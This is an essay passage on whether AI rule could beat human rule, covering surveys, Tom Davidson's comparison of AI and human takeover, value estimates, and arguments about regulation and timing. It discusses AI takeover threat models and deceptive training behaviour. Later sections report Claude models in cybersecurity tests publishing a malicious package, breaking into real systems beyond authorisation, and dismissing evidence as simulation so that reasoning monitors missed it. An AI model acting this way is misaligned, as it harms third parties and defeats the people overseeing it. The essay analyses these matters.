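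Most of these distrustful people want institutions to control AI more tightly. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Since 74% distrusted the companies' leaders, at least 60% of adults held both views. So at least four fifths of those who distrusted the leaders supported independent standards.

People who are pessimistic about AI also tend to want more government regulation of it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, found that 83% of those expecting AI's impact to be very negative thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43% of those expecting a very positive impact. People who say this are criticizing the government, but they also assume it could do more, and they would have less reason to want regulation if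 they had given up on government altogether.

The Rutgers survey gives a more direct hint about how trust in government relates to trust in AI. In late 2024, under a Democratic president, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, under a Republican president, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. Both times, the president's party was more confident, whereas we might expect the opposite if people turned to AI as a substitute for leaders they distrusted. Perhaps people see AI as belonging to whoever is in power, or perhaps Republicans followed Trump's enthusiasm for it. Party averages from two dates can't show which explanation is right, but they don't support the idea that distrust of the government in power makes people trust AI.

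### Algorithms in parliament

Some older surveys seem to show wide support for AI rule. For its 2019 report *European Tech Insights*, IE University in Madrid surveyed about 2,500 adults in eight European countries. A quarter were somewhat or totally in favour of letting AI make important decisions about running their country. The researchers suggested that growing mistrust of politicians probably explained this support. In the university's survey two years later, 51% of Europeans approved of replacing some national parliamentarians with an algorithm.

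The 2021 question combined two proposals, so someone who thought there were too many politicians could agree without caring much about the algorithm. The remaining members of parliament could also outvote the algorithm, and a later parliament could remove it, so supporting this arrangement is very different from wanting a superintelligence that nobody can overrule.

Differences between countries only partly fit the mistrust explanation. In 2021, 66% of people in Spain and 59% in Italy approved, and trust in politicians is low in both. But 75% of respondents in China also approved, even though surveys there routinely record very high trust in government. (People may not feel free to answer such surveys honestly.) In 2019, approval was highest in the Netherlands, at 43%, where trust in government is fairly high by European standards. Confidence in technology, or in a government that already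 uses a lot of it, could explain these results as well as despair about politicians can.

Studies of individuals give the mistrust explanation somewhat more support. In *Why Real Citizens Would Turn to Artificial Leaders* (2021), Nicolas Spatola and Karl MacDorman found that people who felt anxious in their relationships were more willing to accept an artificial leader, and that lower trust in politicians helped explain this. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that regularly surveys people in dozens of countries about AI, reported in 2025 that participants tended to trust their AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But people can trust a source of advice without wanting it to govern.

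Support for AI in politics depends considerably on how much power the AI would have. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich tested this in a 2020 experiment in which 572 people in Germany judged different ways of making decisions in the European Union. When elected institutions worked together with an AI, participants considered the process and the results about as legitimate as when elected institutions decided alone, though they considered the arrangement less open to citizens' participation. They tended to regard decisions made by the AI alone as illegitimate. So even if distrust makes people more open to AI in politics, they may still be far from willing to let it rule.

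### The need for chaos

Some people are so hostile to institutions that they would like to see them destroyed. The political scientists Michael Bang Petersen, Mathias Osmundsen and Kevin Arceneaux call this attitude the "Need for Chaos" and measure it by how far people agree with eight statements, such as that society should be burned to the ground, or that they fantasise about a natural disaster wiping out most of humanity so that a small group can start again. Other statements are about destroying beautiful things and needing chaos to avoid boredom.

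In an early version of their research, presented in 2018, 24% of Americans surveyed agreed that society should be burned to the ground, and 40% agreed that we cannot fix our social institutions and need to tear them down and start over. But someone can agree with one statement without scoring high on the whole scale, and the statement about institutions could appeal to an ordinary radical who wants a new constitution. People may also agree with a dramatic survey statement to express annoyance.

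The researchers' 2023 article in the *American Political Science Review* drew on eight studies of people in the United States. The need for chaos was strongest in people who wanted status and felt pushed to the margins of society. It also predicted willingness to share hostile political rumours, even after the researchers accounted for party loyalty. The researchers think these people hope to gain status when the existing order collapses. Distrust of institutions is part of this attitude, since several of the statements express it directly, but resentment about one's own position seems to drive the attitude.

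In 2021, Arceneaux, Petersen and colleagues analysed representative surveys from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. They found that some people with these attitudes wanted to rebuild society, while others seemed to enjoy destruction for its own sake.

An AI takeover would disappoint many of them. Those who hope to rise after a collapse need a society with high positions for humans, and a superintelligence that ran everything would probably leave none. Those who want to rebuild would get no chance to if AI kept permanent control. Those who enjoy destruction might welcome the upheaval but would have no particular reason to want AI to govern afterwards. They also don't resemble the well-connected successionists at the New York symposium.

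People who want an algorithm in parliament usually want government to work better, and they can support the idea while expecting voters to keep the final say. People who want chaos reject the present order regardless of what replaces it. Preferring an AI takeover means choosing a particular and possibly permanent successor to human government. None of the surveys described so far included a question about whether people wanted AI to seize power, so they don't measure that preference directly or show whether distrust of institutions predicts it. Blue Rose's question about a world run by superintelligent AI comes closest, but the published results don't break down the answers by trust in government.

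Testing whether distrust of institutions predicts the preference would require a survey that named the alternatives. Respondents could rank decent human government, rule by a superintelligence, and rule by a small group of humans who control one, then estimate how likely decent government is. The survey could measure their trust in institutions separately. A simpler poll could easily misclassify people like the LessWrong commenter, who preferred extinction by AI to rule by a corrupt elite but would presumably press Blue Rose's button to stop AI from advancing.

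## Would AI rule be safer than rule by powerful humans?

Most people who distrust the powerful want tighter control of AI, but a few conclude that an AI would rule better than the kind of person who would take over the world. Tom Davidson made the most detailed case for this in Forethought's note on human takeover, published in January 2025 and revised that May. He called it a rough note, and it drew dozens of comments on LessWrong.

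Davidson compares human takeover with AI takeover and expects AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, because training rewards decency more reliably than evolution or upbringing does. He accepts that an AI that seized power would probably be worse than the average AI, but he thinks a human who seized power would probably fall further below the human average. He also expects the AI to make fewer catastrophic mistakes.

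### What evolution and training reward

Davidson thinks people fall far short of their own moral standards, whereas the AI models of early 2025 were humble, cooperative and kind. Evolution favoured humans who were selfish when they could get away with it. Selfishness often benefits people within a single lifetime too, since society can't read their thoughts or watch them constantly.

In one stage of training an AI model, people rate its answers, and the training process strengthens whatever produced the highly rated ones. Davidson argues that developers can therefore reward honesty and kindness far more consistently than parents or courts can with people, while monitoring what the model does and even what it thinks.

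He weakened this claim when he revised the note. In the January version, published by Forethought, he wrote that AIs "are only ever rewarded for being nice and helpful". In May he changed "being" to "appearing" and limited the claim to that stage of training. He also added that models first learn from text containing plenty of selfishness and malice.

The new wording is still open to a serious objection, raised by a LessWrong commenter on Forethought's note. A sufficiently capable AI, even one that cared only about making paperclips, would behave as well as possible during training, because good behaviour would protect it until it could act freely. If so, rewarding good behaviour can't separate good goals from bad ones. Davidson admits that supervising superhuman AI may be hard, but hopes that "bootstrapping" might work, presumably with trusted AI systems checking slightly more capable ones.

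Other commenters argued about whether Anthropic's model Claude is nice or only acts nice. One compared Claude to an alien that has landed on Earth and realised that humans will kill it if it isn't pleasant. Another replied that Claude should then drop the act if it were tricked into believing it had taken over the world, and asked whether anyone had evidence of this. The second commenter thought that if a system plays the same role in every relevant situation, that role is its character. This is a sensible standard for existing models, but nobody can safely test a superintelligence by putting it in charge of the world.

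Davidson may also be too hard on people. A commenter pointed out that people often offer an even split in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The commenter also expected AI agents to behave much like humans once they had similar opportunities and temptations.

The commenter did see one reason AI might behave better. A large restaurant chain often treats customers better than a small restaurant does because it has more reputation to lose, and an AI company is in a similar position. But this restraint depends on customers and courts being able to punish the company, which they couldn't do after a takeover.

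### Who would seize power?

Even if the average AI is better than the average person, neither is likely to take over the world, so Davidson tries to compare the humans who would seize power with the AIs that would.

He begins with a graph of values on a scale from evil to saintly, with a line below which someone is bad enough to seize power. Human values form a narrow curve because we know fairly well what people are like. AI values form a curve with a higher average but a much wider spread, because nobody knows what future systems will care about.

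A made-up example shows why the spread of scores matters. Suppose human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, AI scores follow one with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, and only humans and AIs that score below −2 seize power. Although AIs are better on average, the ones that seize power are worse than the humans who do, with an average score of about −3.6, compared with about −2.4.

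Davidson thinks this graph leaves out an important factor, which is how willing someone is to cooperate and follow rules. This affects whether they take over more than their goals do, since people with admirable goals may seize power to achieve them and people with selfish goals may still respect the law. In an AI, this willingness includes corrigibility, or letting humans correct it or switch it off. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the system corrigible, but weaker evidence that they had failed to give it good values, because the AI might want roughly what we want and have no scruples about imposing it.

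He also doubts that an AI's values would be alien. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and AI learn, so an AI would probably pursue goals that people recognise and broadly approve of. One commenter called this fundamentally mistaken, because AI systems trained by trial and error routinely learn goals their trainers didn't intend. In one case, a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead.

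Another commenter replied that wanting the wrong thing isn't the same as wanting something humans can't understand. The critic agreed, but still expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to describe in human terms, and admitted having no strong evidence for this. The distinction would matter little to anyone living under such an AI, because a future devoted to rulers would be almost worthless even though it would be easy to understand.

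Davidson expects anyone who seized control of the world to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). Humans also sometimes hurt others out of sadism or revenge, which he considers less likely in an AI. This part of his argument matters most to people who think tyranny could be worse than extinction, because an indifferent ruler might kill everyone, but a sadistic one might keep people alive to suffer. But he also notes that people often behave badly to gain something, and a ruler with unlimited wealth and no rivals would have less to gain.

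One commenter thought a human ruler would at least keep humanity alive, because most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, even if they only want others to cower. Another replied that history can't settle this, since no human has ever had that much power and past conquerors needed followers. This commenter argued that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he had been able to replace anyone with a machine he preferred. The first answered that the survivors would still have some chance of a better future, whereas extinction would leave none.

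A human takeover might also be easier to recover from, because human rulers can die or change their minds. But this advantage could disappear soon after the takeover, because a ruler with a superintelligence would ask it how to stay in power, and it might even be able to stop the ruler from ageing.

### Does competence favour AI?

Davidson calls AI's greater competence "a very big deal". He worries that a human ruler would make enormous mistakes, for instance in handling threats from other powerful actors or technologies that let a few people destroy civilisation. An AI capable of taking over the world would have to be extremely intelligent, so he expects it to avoid such mistakes. In January he also wrote that competence in political leaders often matters more than good values, but the May version omits this.

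He concedes that a human who followed an AI's advice could handle these problems equally well. Since the human in his scenario already has very powerful AI, competence is a reason to prefer AI takeover only if the ruler would ignore good advice. Dictators often do, but the argument then depends on the ruler's character again.

Competence also makes a ruler with bad goals more dangerous. One commenter considered humans scarier than an AI of equal power, but thought a superintelligence could do more damage, because a human can't dominate the world without many other people's cooperation. That would be a good reason to fear AI more in today's world, but in Davidson's scenario the human has an obedient superintelligence and may not need anyone's cooperation.

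### Has AI become nicer or more ruthless?

Davidson's most serious doubt was whether future AI would resemble the models he admired. He expected developers to run short of internet text and increasingly train AI on tasks a computer can score, such as writing software. This would favour drives such as wanting to make progress minute by minute, avoid anything unnecessary for the task, and solve difficult problems. An AI with mainly these drives might use the future for something humans would consider almost worthless. He still thought some training in kindness would lead it to create a lot of value.

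The effect might vary by job. Davidson expected AI counsellors to receive plenty of training in kindness, and AI systems for logistics or engineering to receive much less. He suggested training AI systems that write code in a simulated company, where they would deal with colleagues and customers. Developers would sometimes check how the systems treated people as well as whether they finished the work.

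The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger thought Davidson's conclusion was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard. He guessed that alignment would have been easy enough for the conclusion to hold if developers had kept to training models to predict text, with a little training on human ratings. But he expected developers to rely much more on rewarding models for results, which he thought would make alignment considerably harder.

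The early evidence on whether models behave better than people came from simple games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. One commenter on Forethought's note quoted an experiment in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for human participants.

Other models were less cooperative. In another game, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to help one another, while groups of GPT-4o agents learned not to. GPT-4 never cooperated again with an opponent that had defected once. The commenter guessed that Claude was more altruistic than the typical Westerner and that most other models were about the same or slightly worse. But these models had no money at stake, and all are now obsolete.

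More recent evidence shows how AI agents can behave when breaking the rules would help them finish a task. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a secret piece of information on a target machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

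In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed the package. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic's researchers reran the model from several points in the incident and added more signs that its surroundings were real, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it continued the attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that had not seen the preceding work were much more likely to conclude from the same evidence that the systems were real, which suggests that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

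The other models' behaviour varied. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorised. It was much less likely to proceed in reruns that included hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its target as real, but it continued in most reruns from that point.

None of the models behaved like an aspiring tyrant. Anthropic found no attempts to conceal evidence, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. In some cases, a model tried to abandon the task. The incidents look much more like the single-minded problem-solving that Davidson feared automated training would produce. An AI like that could still be a terrible ruler, because it might explain away evidence that its plans were hurting people.

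The incidents also weaken Davidson's claim that developers can monitor what an AI thinks. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on operational failures, because the models had said they were in a simulation. It later decided it had trusted those statements too much.

Anthropic also tested whether automated monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as fake. Newer monitors, designed to block such behaviour as it happens, caught the attack reliably.

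The configuration error doesn't explain everything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 had internet access by design and still took a series of unauthorised actions.

To see how common such behaviour was, Anthropic simulated the situation and counted severely harmful actions, such as deceiving a person or planting malicious software. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%.

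These rates probably exaggerate how often the models would cause such harm in ordinary use, because the automated system that ran the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, which makes its behaviour harder to condemn.

The assessment also has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether a human security tester would have behaved better. A human who broke into a company would risk prison, which would discourage even a selfish person. AI may still be nicer than people, but the evidence for this is weaker than it seemed in early 2025, when Davidson judged AI largely by its pleasant personality. A model can be pleasant in conversation and reckless during a long, difficult task. Anthropic admits that its pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

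Davidson's view that developers can shape an AI's character through training has some support. Anthropic found that this kind of biased reasoning had become less common in its newer models, and that more alignment training reduced it. But progress with current models may not continue with superintelligence. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that the evidence so far doesn't rule out alignment being as difficult as the Apollo moon programme, which took a very large number of people years of work.

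### How much would an AI takeover be worth?

In December 2023, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated that AIs that took over would achieve perhaps 10–30% of the value that humans would achieve if they stayed in control. The estimate came in an exchange with Matthew Barnett, another AI researcher, under Barnett's Effective Altruism Forum question *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?* (2023).

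Greenblatt gave AI takeover about a 25% chance and defined it as AI seizing power illegally or against the normal rules for transferring it. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to give the AI the values they wanted. He asked readers to imagine a system trained on huge amounts of low-quality text, then rewarded for results in ways that taught it to deceive its supervisors. He thought the typical case would be somewhat better than that, but he still trusted Western governments and AI companies to make better decisions than such a system. His low opinion of AI rule therefore depended partly on moderate optimism about these institutions.

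Barnett thought that AI deserved a higher score. Greenblatt had said that he would be happier to leave the universe to aliens than to AI, and valued alien control at perhaps 50–90% of human control. Barnett found this strange. AI learns from human writing and people will try hard to align it, so he questioned why its values would be further from ours than those of aliens. He also pointed out that humans lie about their motives, and that someone who became world dictator might act very differently from how they had promised.

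An AI that learns from human writing will know about human values but may not be committed to them, just as a con artist may understand honesty very well without being honest. Greenblatt quoted the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thought comparing AI to a corporation was as accurate as comparing it to a child. Christiano imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading throughout the universe in pursuit of profit, and thought it far from obvious that this would have any moral value.

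Greenblatt asked Barnett for numbers, and they were similar to his own. Barnett valued aligned AI at 100% if built immediately and 50% if built in a century, and unaligned AI at 15% if built immediately and 25% if built in a century. He halved the value of aligned AI for the delay because he cares especially about people who are alive now, most of whom would be dead in a hundred years. By these figures, building AI immediately is better than waiting a century for certain alignment only if the immediate AI has more than about a 41% chance of being aligned.

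Both men treated their numbers as rough guesses. Barnett said he hadn't thought much about the exact figures, and Greenblatt had spent about one working day on the question. He also doubted that the people whose judgement he trusted had spent even three years of full-time work on it combined.

### When would AI rule be the better bet?

Davidson's ranking of the two takeovers leaves out the chance that humans would govern decently. A simple calculation can include it.

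Suppose a good future is worth 1, whether led by humans or AI, and extinction is worth 0. Let p be the probability that human control ends in tyranny, and assume that it otherwise goes well. The tyranny is worth t, which is negative if it would be worse than extinction. Let q be the probability that uncontrolled AI turns out well, and assume that it otherwise causes extinction. The expected value of human control is then (1 − p) + pt and that of uncontrolled AI is q, so uncontrolled AI has the higher expected value if q > (1 − p) + pt.

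The table shows how high q has to be.

| Chance of tyranny (p) | Tyranny worth half a good future (t = 0.5) | Tyranny as bad as extinction (t = 0) | Tyranny much worse than extinction (t = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | above 0.9 | above 0.8 | above 0.6 |
| 0.5 | above 0.75 | above 0.5 | any chance above 0 |
| 1 | above 0.5 | any chance above 0 | AI always preferred |

Someone who sees a 20% chance of tyranny and considers it as bad as extinction needs to be at least 80% confident that uncontrolled AI will turn out well before choosing it. If the chance of tyranny is 50% and t is −1, the good and bad human futures cancel out, so even a one-in-a-million chance that AI turns out well is enough to favor uncontrolled AI.

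Davidson assumes that some kind of takeover happens, so his comparison is the one in the bottom row. AI rule comes out ahead much more easily there than in the rows above.

The result depends most on the value assigned to tyranny. Rating tyranny as worse than extinction makes AI look far better, but the calculation leaves out the possibility that uncontrolled AI could also be worse than extinction. Davidson thinks AI is less likely than humans to be cruel, but one commenter on Forethought's note warned that a partly aligned AI might be worse than a completely alien one, presumably because it would care enough about humans to keep them around. If uncontrolled AI has a 10% chance of producing a future worth −1, q must exceed 0.1 in the case where any value above 0 was previously enough.

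The threshold for q also depends on the chance of recovering from tyranny. If a tyranny has a 40% chance of eventually giving way to a future worth 1, and otherwise leads to one worth −1, its average value is −0.2. With a 50% chance of tyranny, q then has to exceed 0.4.

Pessimism about institutions can raise the estimated chance of tyranny or lower the value placed on human government that never becomes tyrannical. Someone who expects mostly war, poverty and mismanagement might value an ordinary human-led future at 0.6. With a 20% chance of a tyranny as bad as extinction, q would then have to exceed 0.48 rather than the earlier 0.8.

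Other people would value a good AI future at less than 1 because they care about humans governing themselves. If they valued it at 0.5, and human rule carried a 20% chance of tyranny worth −1, AI rule would be the worse choice even if it were certain to go well.

Using separate values for p and q also hides the fact that both depend on how hard alignment is, as Hubinger's comment suggests. If alignment is easy, uncontrolled AI is more likely to turn out well, but a would-be dictator is also more likely to get an obedient superintelligence. If alignment is hard, neither is likely. Suppose that q is 0.7 and p is 0.4 if alignment is easy, that q is 0.05 and p is 0.1 if it is hard, and that tyranny is worth −1. In the easy case, uncontrolled AI is worth 0.7 and human control 0.2. In the hard case, uncontrolled AI is worth 0.05 and human control 0.8, provided that people hold off building superintelligence.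 If the two cases are equally likely, human control is worth 0.5 on average and uncontrolled AI 0.375. Bad institutions may also build bad AI, in which case q would fall as p rises.

Greenblatt's estimate doesn't fit neatly into this calculation, because he measured the value of AI takeover as a share of the value of human control. Taken literally, it means human control is better whenever its value is above 0. Someone would need a much darker view of human government than Greenblatt's to conclude the opposite.

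The calculation also treats the chance of tyranny as fixed. If tyranny is worth −1 and has a 50% chance of happening, human control is worth 0. Reducing that chance to 10% would raise its value to 0.8, and uncontrolled AI would then need more than an 80% chance of turning out well to be worth more. The more someone fears tyranny, the more they gain by preventing it, so this fear is a reason to look for safeguards before giving up on human control.

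Some safeguards would help against takeover by both humans and AI. One commenter on Davidson's note worried that an AI company might refuse to use a dangerous model itself but fail to stop someone from stealing it. The thief would probably be a worse ruler than most people who might otherwise control a superintelligence. Better security would make it harder for anyone to steal the model and for the AI to escape.

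## Why do some expect slow, governed development to turn out worse?

Some people distrust human leadership because they expect governments and companies to mean reasonably well but still handle AI badly, through being slow, short-sighted or unable to cooperate. On this view, careful, supervised development would waste most of what AI offers or turn out worse than rushed development.

They disagree about what is wrong with institutions. The blogger Scott Alexander blames competition and hopes for something powerful enough to end it. The economist Robin Hanson, the investor Peter Thiel and accelerationists fear competition less than they fear whoever would end it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points to the people who will die during a delay, which would be a loss even under perfect governments.

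### Competition that nobody can stop

Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes multipolar traps, in which competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something they all value. Those who refuse lose to those who don't, until everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody is ahead.

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste lowers every farm's income by $1. A filter that removes the waste costs $300 a month. If all the farmers run filters, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches the filter off saves $300 and loses only $1, so they are all tempted to do it. If they all switch their filters off, they earn nothing.

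A government could fine the polluters, but governments compete too. A country that gives up an advantage for its people's sake may lose to one that doesn't. Alexander considered authoritarian rule as a solution, but thought such a society probably couldn't compete with less constrained foreign ones. He also thought some of our protection from the worst traps is physical. For instance, employers can't work people around the clock because people, unlike machines, need sleep.

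He concluded that humanity's best hope was a "Gardener", a superintelligence that cares about human values and is strong enough to stop competition from destroying them. This argument supports giving up human control, but only to an AI with the right values, and it gives no reason to hurry. AI companies in a race are in the same position as the fish farmers, with safety testing in place of the filter. If they skip testing to keep up with one another, we have little reason to expect them to build a good Gardener.

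*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, accuses Alexander of treating people as completely selfish and suggests that niceness could win if people were only 95% selfish. That wouldn't be enough in the fish farm example. A farmer who switches off the filter gains $299 and costs the other farmers $999 in total. Someone who cares 5% as much about other people's money as their own would count that loss as about $50 and still switch off the filter. To leave it on, they would have to value other people's money at about 30% of their own.

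But mild concern for others might be enough for the farmers to vote for an inspector, which would cost each of them very little. Governments have escaped some real traps in a similar way. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although each could have saved money by leaving the effort to others.

### Rules that only tighten

Accelerationists think competition is the solution. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, a 2023 conversation with Marc Andreessen, Beff Jezos recalled that he and the movement's other founders had bonded by making fun of effective altruists, AI safety and the "hallmonitor complex", by which he meant people who seek to control everyone's lives.

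Jezos had given a more theoretical case the year before in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He relied on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which implies that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Suppose half of an industry is made up of companies that double in size every year, and the other half of companies that don't grow. The industry grows by 50% in the first year. By then the fast growers make up two thirds of it, so it grows by 67% in the second. If every company grew by 50% a year instead, the industry's growth rate would stay at 50%. Jezos thinks regulation slows progress by suppressing these differences.

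He also thinks regulators can't know enough to steer a complex society. They rely on simple models, information degrades as it travels up a hierarchy, and the system fails if the people at the top are corrupt. He thinks even total surveillance wouldn't help, because officials would still have to reduce what they saw to something humans can understand.

Accelerationists often add that rules are easier to introduce than to remove. A new rule usually has an alarming story behind it and officials whose jobs depend on enforcing it, while nobody can identify the people whom a missing invention would have saved. Andreessen argued on those people's behalf in his 2023 manifesto, where he wrote that slowing AI would cause preventable deaths and called such deaths "a form of murder".

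*Why Excess Regulation?* (Hanson, 2026) describes society as a set of linked systems, such as firms, nations and cultures, that adapt at different speeds. If these systems influenced one another equally, the fast adapters would tend to drive the slow ones. On this account, regulation presumably becomes excessive when slow-moving governments influence firms more than firms influence them.

Nuclear power is a fair example of what these writers fear. Hanson says strong regulation greatly increased its costs and limited its potential. People blame regulators for accidents but don't credit them for cheap electricity, and something similar could happen with AI in medicine. But governments also loosen regulation, as when the US Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and later closed the agency that had set their fares.

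A bigger problem with Jezos's theory is that fitness in Fisher's theorem means success at surviving and multiplying, which needn't be good for people. One reader of Jezos's post imagined a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because the nutrients in her body will feed younger organisms. Learning by trial and error also requires someone to survive the errors. Other companies can learn when a bad product ruins its maker, but nobody could learn from an AI that killed everyone.

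Disliking regulation is a reason to want faster AI development, and Andreessen combines that dislike with support for human control. Jezos goes further and wants people to have faith in the process of adaptation and let it run, so nobody would direct it. He is trusting markets rather than proposing an AI ruler. His lack of allegiance to biological life is a separate value judgement, and people can share his view of regulators without sharing that judgement.

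### The fear of a world government

If AI is dangerous wherever people build it, rules that apply in only one country won't be enough. Hanson and Thiel worry about the kind of government that could enforce rules everywhere.

In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson notes that empires rise and fall, and asks whether global governance is more like an empire or like an industry that stays healthy because new competitors can enter. A world government would have no competitors. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says he has long worried that a world government might rot, "commit civilizational suicide" or prevent the settlement of space.

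Hanson doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks existing forms of government are too incompetent to run the whole world for long. He worries more about a competent world government with bad values. This could come about through futarchy, his proposal for a system in which voters choose goals and betting markets are used to select the policies most likely to achieve them.

Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data analysis company Palantir, combines the fear of world government with a theory of stagnation. In the *New York Times* interview discussed in *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025), he confirms that he has long found technological progress disappointing. According to *EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, people fight over a limited pool of resources when there is no growth. On this view, people should accept more risk from AI because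 it appears to be the only technology likely to bring growth soon.

In September 2025 Peter Thiel gave four lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver who takes over the world near its end in Christian tradition. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes him saying that in this century "the Antichrist is a Luddite who wants to stop all science." He expected such a ruler to talk constantly about catastrophe and promise "peace and safety" until frightened people accepted a single world state. He called Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" because he thought they were arguing for that state.

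Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that Thiel's description of the Antichrist closely matches the people who want to regulate his investments. Lichtenberg also thinks the theory makes discussion impossible, since nobody can debate the details of an AI law in good faith if its supporters serve the Antichrist. These objections are a good reason to be wary of Thiel's framing, but the underlying worry doesn't depend on theology or his finances, because frightened people do accept emergency powers and nobody could emigrate from a world state.

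But countries can enforce an agreement without a world state. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in many countries and has no army or power to tax. The intrusiveness of AI inspections would depend largely on the technology. Inspectors could watch a few enormous data centres without troubling most people, but if anyone could build a superintelligence on a home computer, inspectors would have to watch everyone.

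Rapid development might also produce a world government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes one. It tentatively prefers that a government lead such a project, because a private company's AGI would by default answer to the chief executive or to corporate rules that nobody designed for political power.

Hanson's and Thiel's reasons for opposing global regulation, and in Thiel's case for moving faster, also count against AI rule. If a single superintelligence governed the world, it would have no competitors and nobody could leave. Alexander's Gardener is a world government with unusually good values, and Hanson and Thiel would want to know who had checked those values. When Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure, Thiel hesitated for a long time before saying yes.

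### The cost of waiting

Thiel's choice of Bostrom as a legionnaire looks odd now, because Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that long delays are usually a mistake from the point of view of people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

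His first model has only two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. He assumes people have 40 years left on average without it. If the launch goes well, people keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely, which gives them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If the probability of disaster is *x*, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* must be below about 97%.

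The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success gave people 60 years instead, the limit would fall to 33%. Life expectancy is also an average, so it would rise from 40 years to 56 even at a 96% risk that everyone dies.

Bostrom then allows people to wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose the initial risk is *p₀* and safety work reduces it at a steady rate *r*. Let *m₀* be the annual death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *m₁* the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The delay that maximises life expectancy is

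*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p₀*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*)]

or zero if this is negative. Starting from a 50% risk, the formula gives these results.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

When safety work is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime. When it is very fast, a short wait is enough. Long delays make sense only in between, and only if the initial risk is high. (If the risk is extremely high and hardly falls, the best choice is never to launch.)

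Bostrom also tries more complicated versions of his model. The best delay is longer if people dislike gambling with their lives, and shorter if life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer. The old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, so giving priority to the worst off also favours launching sooner.

The most useful version of this argument separates the time before AGI exists from the time between building it and deploying it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and get its help. He therefore thinks the best plan, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deployment.

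All of this leaves out future generations. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile for their sake if the delays reduced the risk of extinction. In a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he wouldn't argue that considering only existing people is the correct approach or the one he would endorse overall. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that an AI apocalypse will kill him before he reaches 65.

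Bostrom lists several ways that a pause could backfire, although the basic argument doesn't depend on pessimism about institutions. Work might move to less scrupulous countries, or into the military if governments exempted national security. A temporary ban might become permanent, and the apparatus that enforced it might push the world towards totalitarianism. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes. He is more comfortable with a leading company using up its own lead to take extra precautions, since such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. He says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

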